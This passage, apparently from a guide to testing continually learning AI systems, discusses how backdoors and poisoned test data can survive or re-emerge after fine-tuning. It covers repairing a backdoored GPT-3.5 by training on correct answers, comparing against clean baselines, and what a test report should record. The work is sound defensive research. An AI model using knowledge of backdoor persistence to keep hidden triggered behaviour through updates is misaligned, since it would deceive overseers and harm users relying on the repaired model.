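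Later training can also bring the material back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that models can recover supposedly forgotten information after a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data, and a model that keeps learning is fine-tuned further with every update. But Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade under clean training, so updates can help or harm, and only repeated measurement will show which is happening.

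If retraining is impossible, the engineers can train the bot on correct answers to the requests that went wrong. This greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT‑3.5 but did not quite remove it. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the repaired model with one trained without the data or, if there is none, with the strongest checkpoint from before the data arrived. They also recommend fine-tuning the repaired model on harmless data to see whether the behaviour returns. Even if the repaired model closely matches the one used for comparison, differences may remain. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned and retrained models can still be told apart on slightly altered inputs, even when no poisoning took place.

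### What the test report should record

As well as listing weaknesses, the report on a learning system should let someone who wasn't there work out what the test did to the model:

- the versions of the model, prompt, filters and index before, during and after the test, with checksums, and the date and data cut-off of every update
- how many test records reached each store, when the engineers deleted them, and who holds the sealed log
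- the questions asked before and after, with the number of bad answers out of the total for each, and the version of any model that marked them
- the smallest change that the comparison could reliably detect
- how the engineers trained the comparison model and how many times, or the reason there wasn't one
- any repair, the good updates it discarded, and the results of asking the questions again afterwards
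- the feedback paths that nobody checked, and the date and person responsible for the next check

Testers should conclude only what the numbers support, which is almost never that "the test did not affect the model." The insurer's testers might instead write: "We found no test records in the training data for the next three updates. Bad answers about claim histories went from 22 in 435 to 25 in 435, a difference that could be due to chance. We would probably have detected a doubling, but not a smaller rise."
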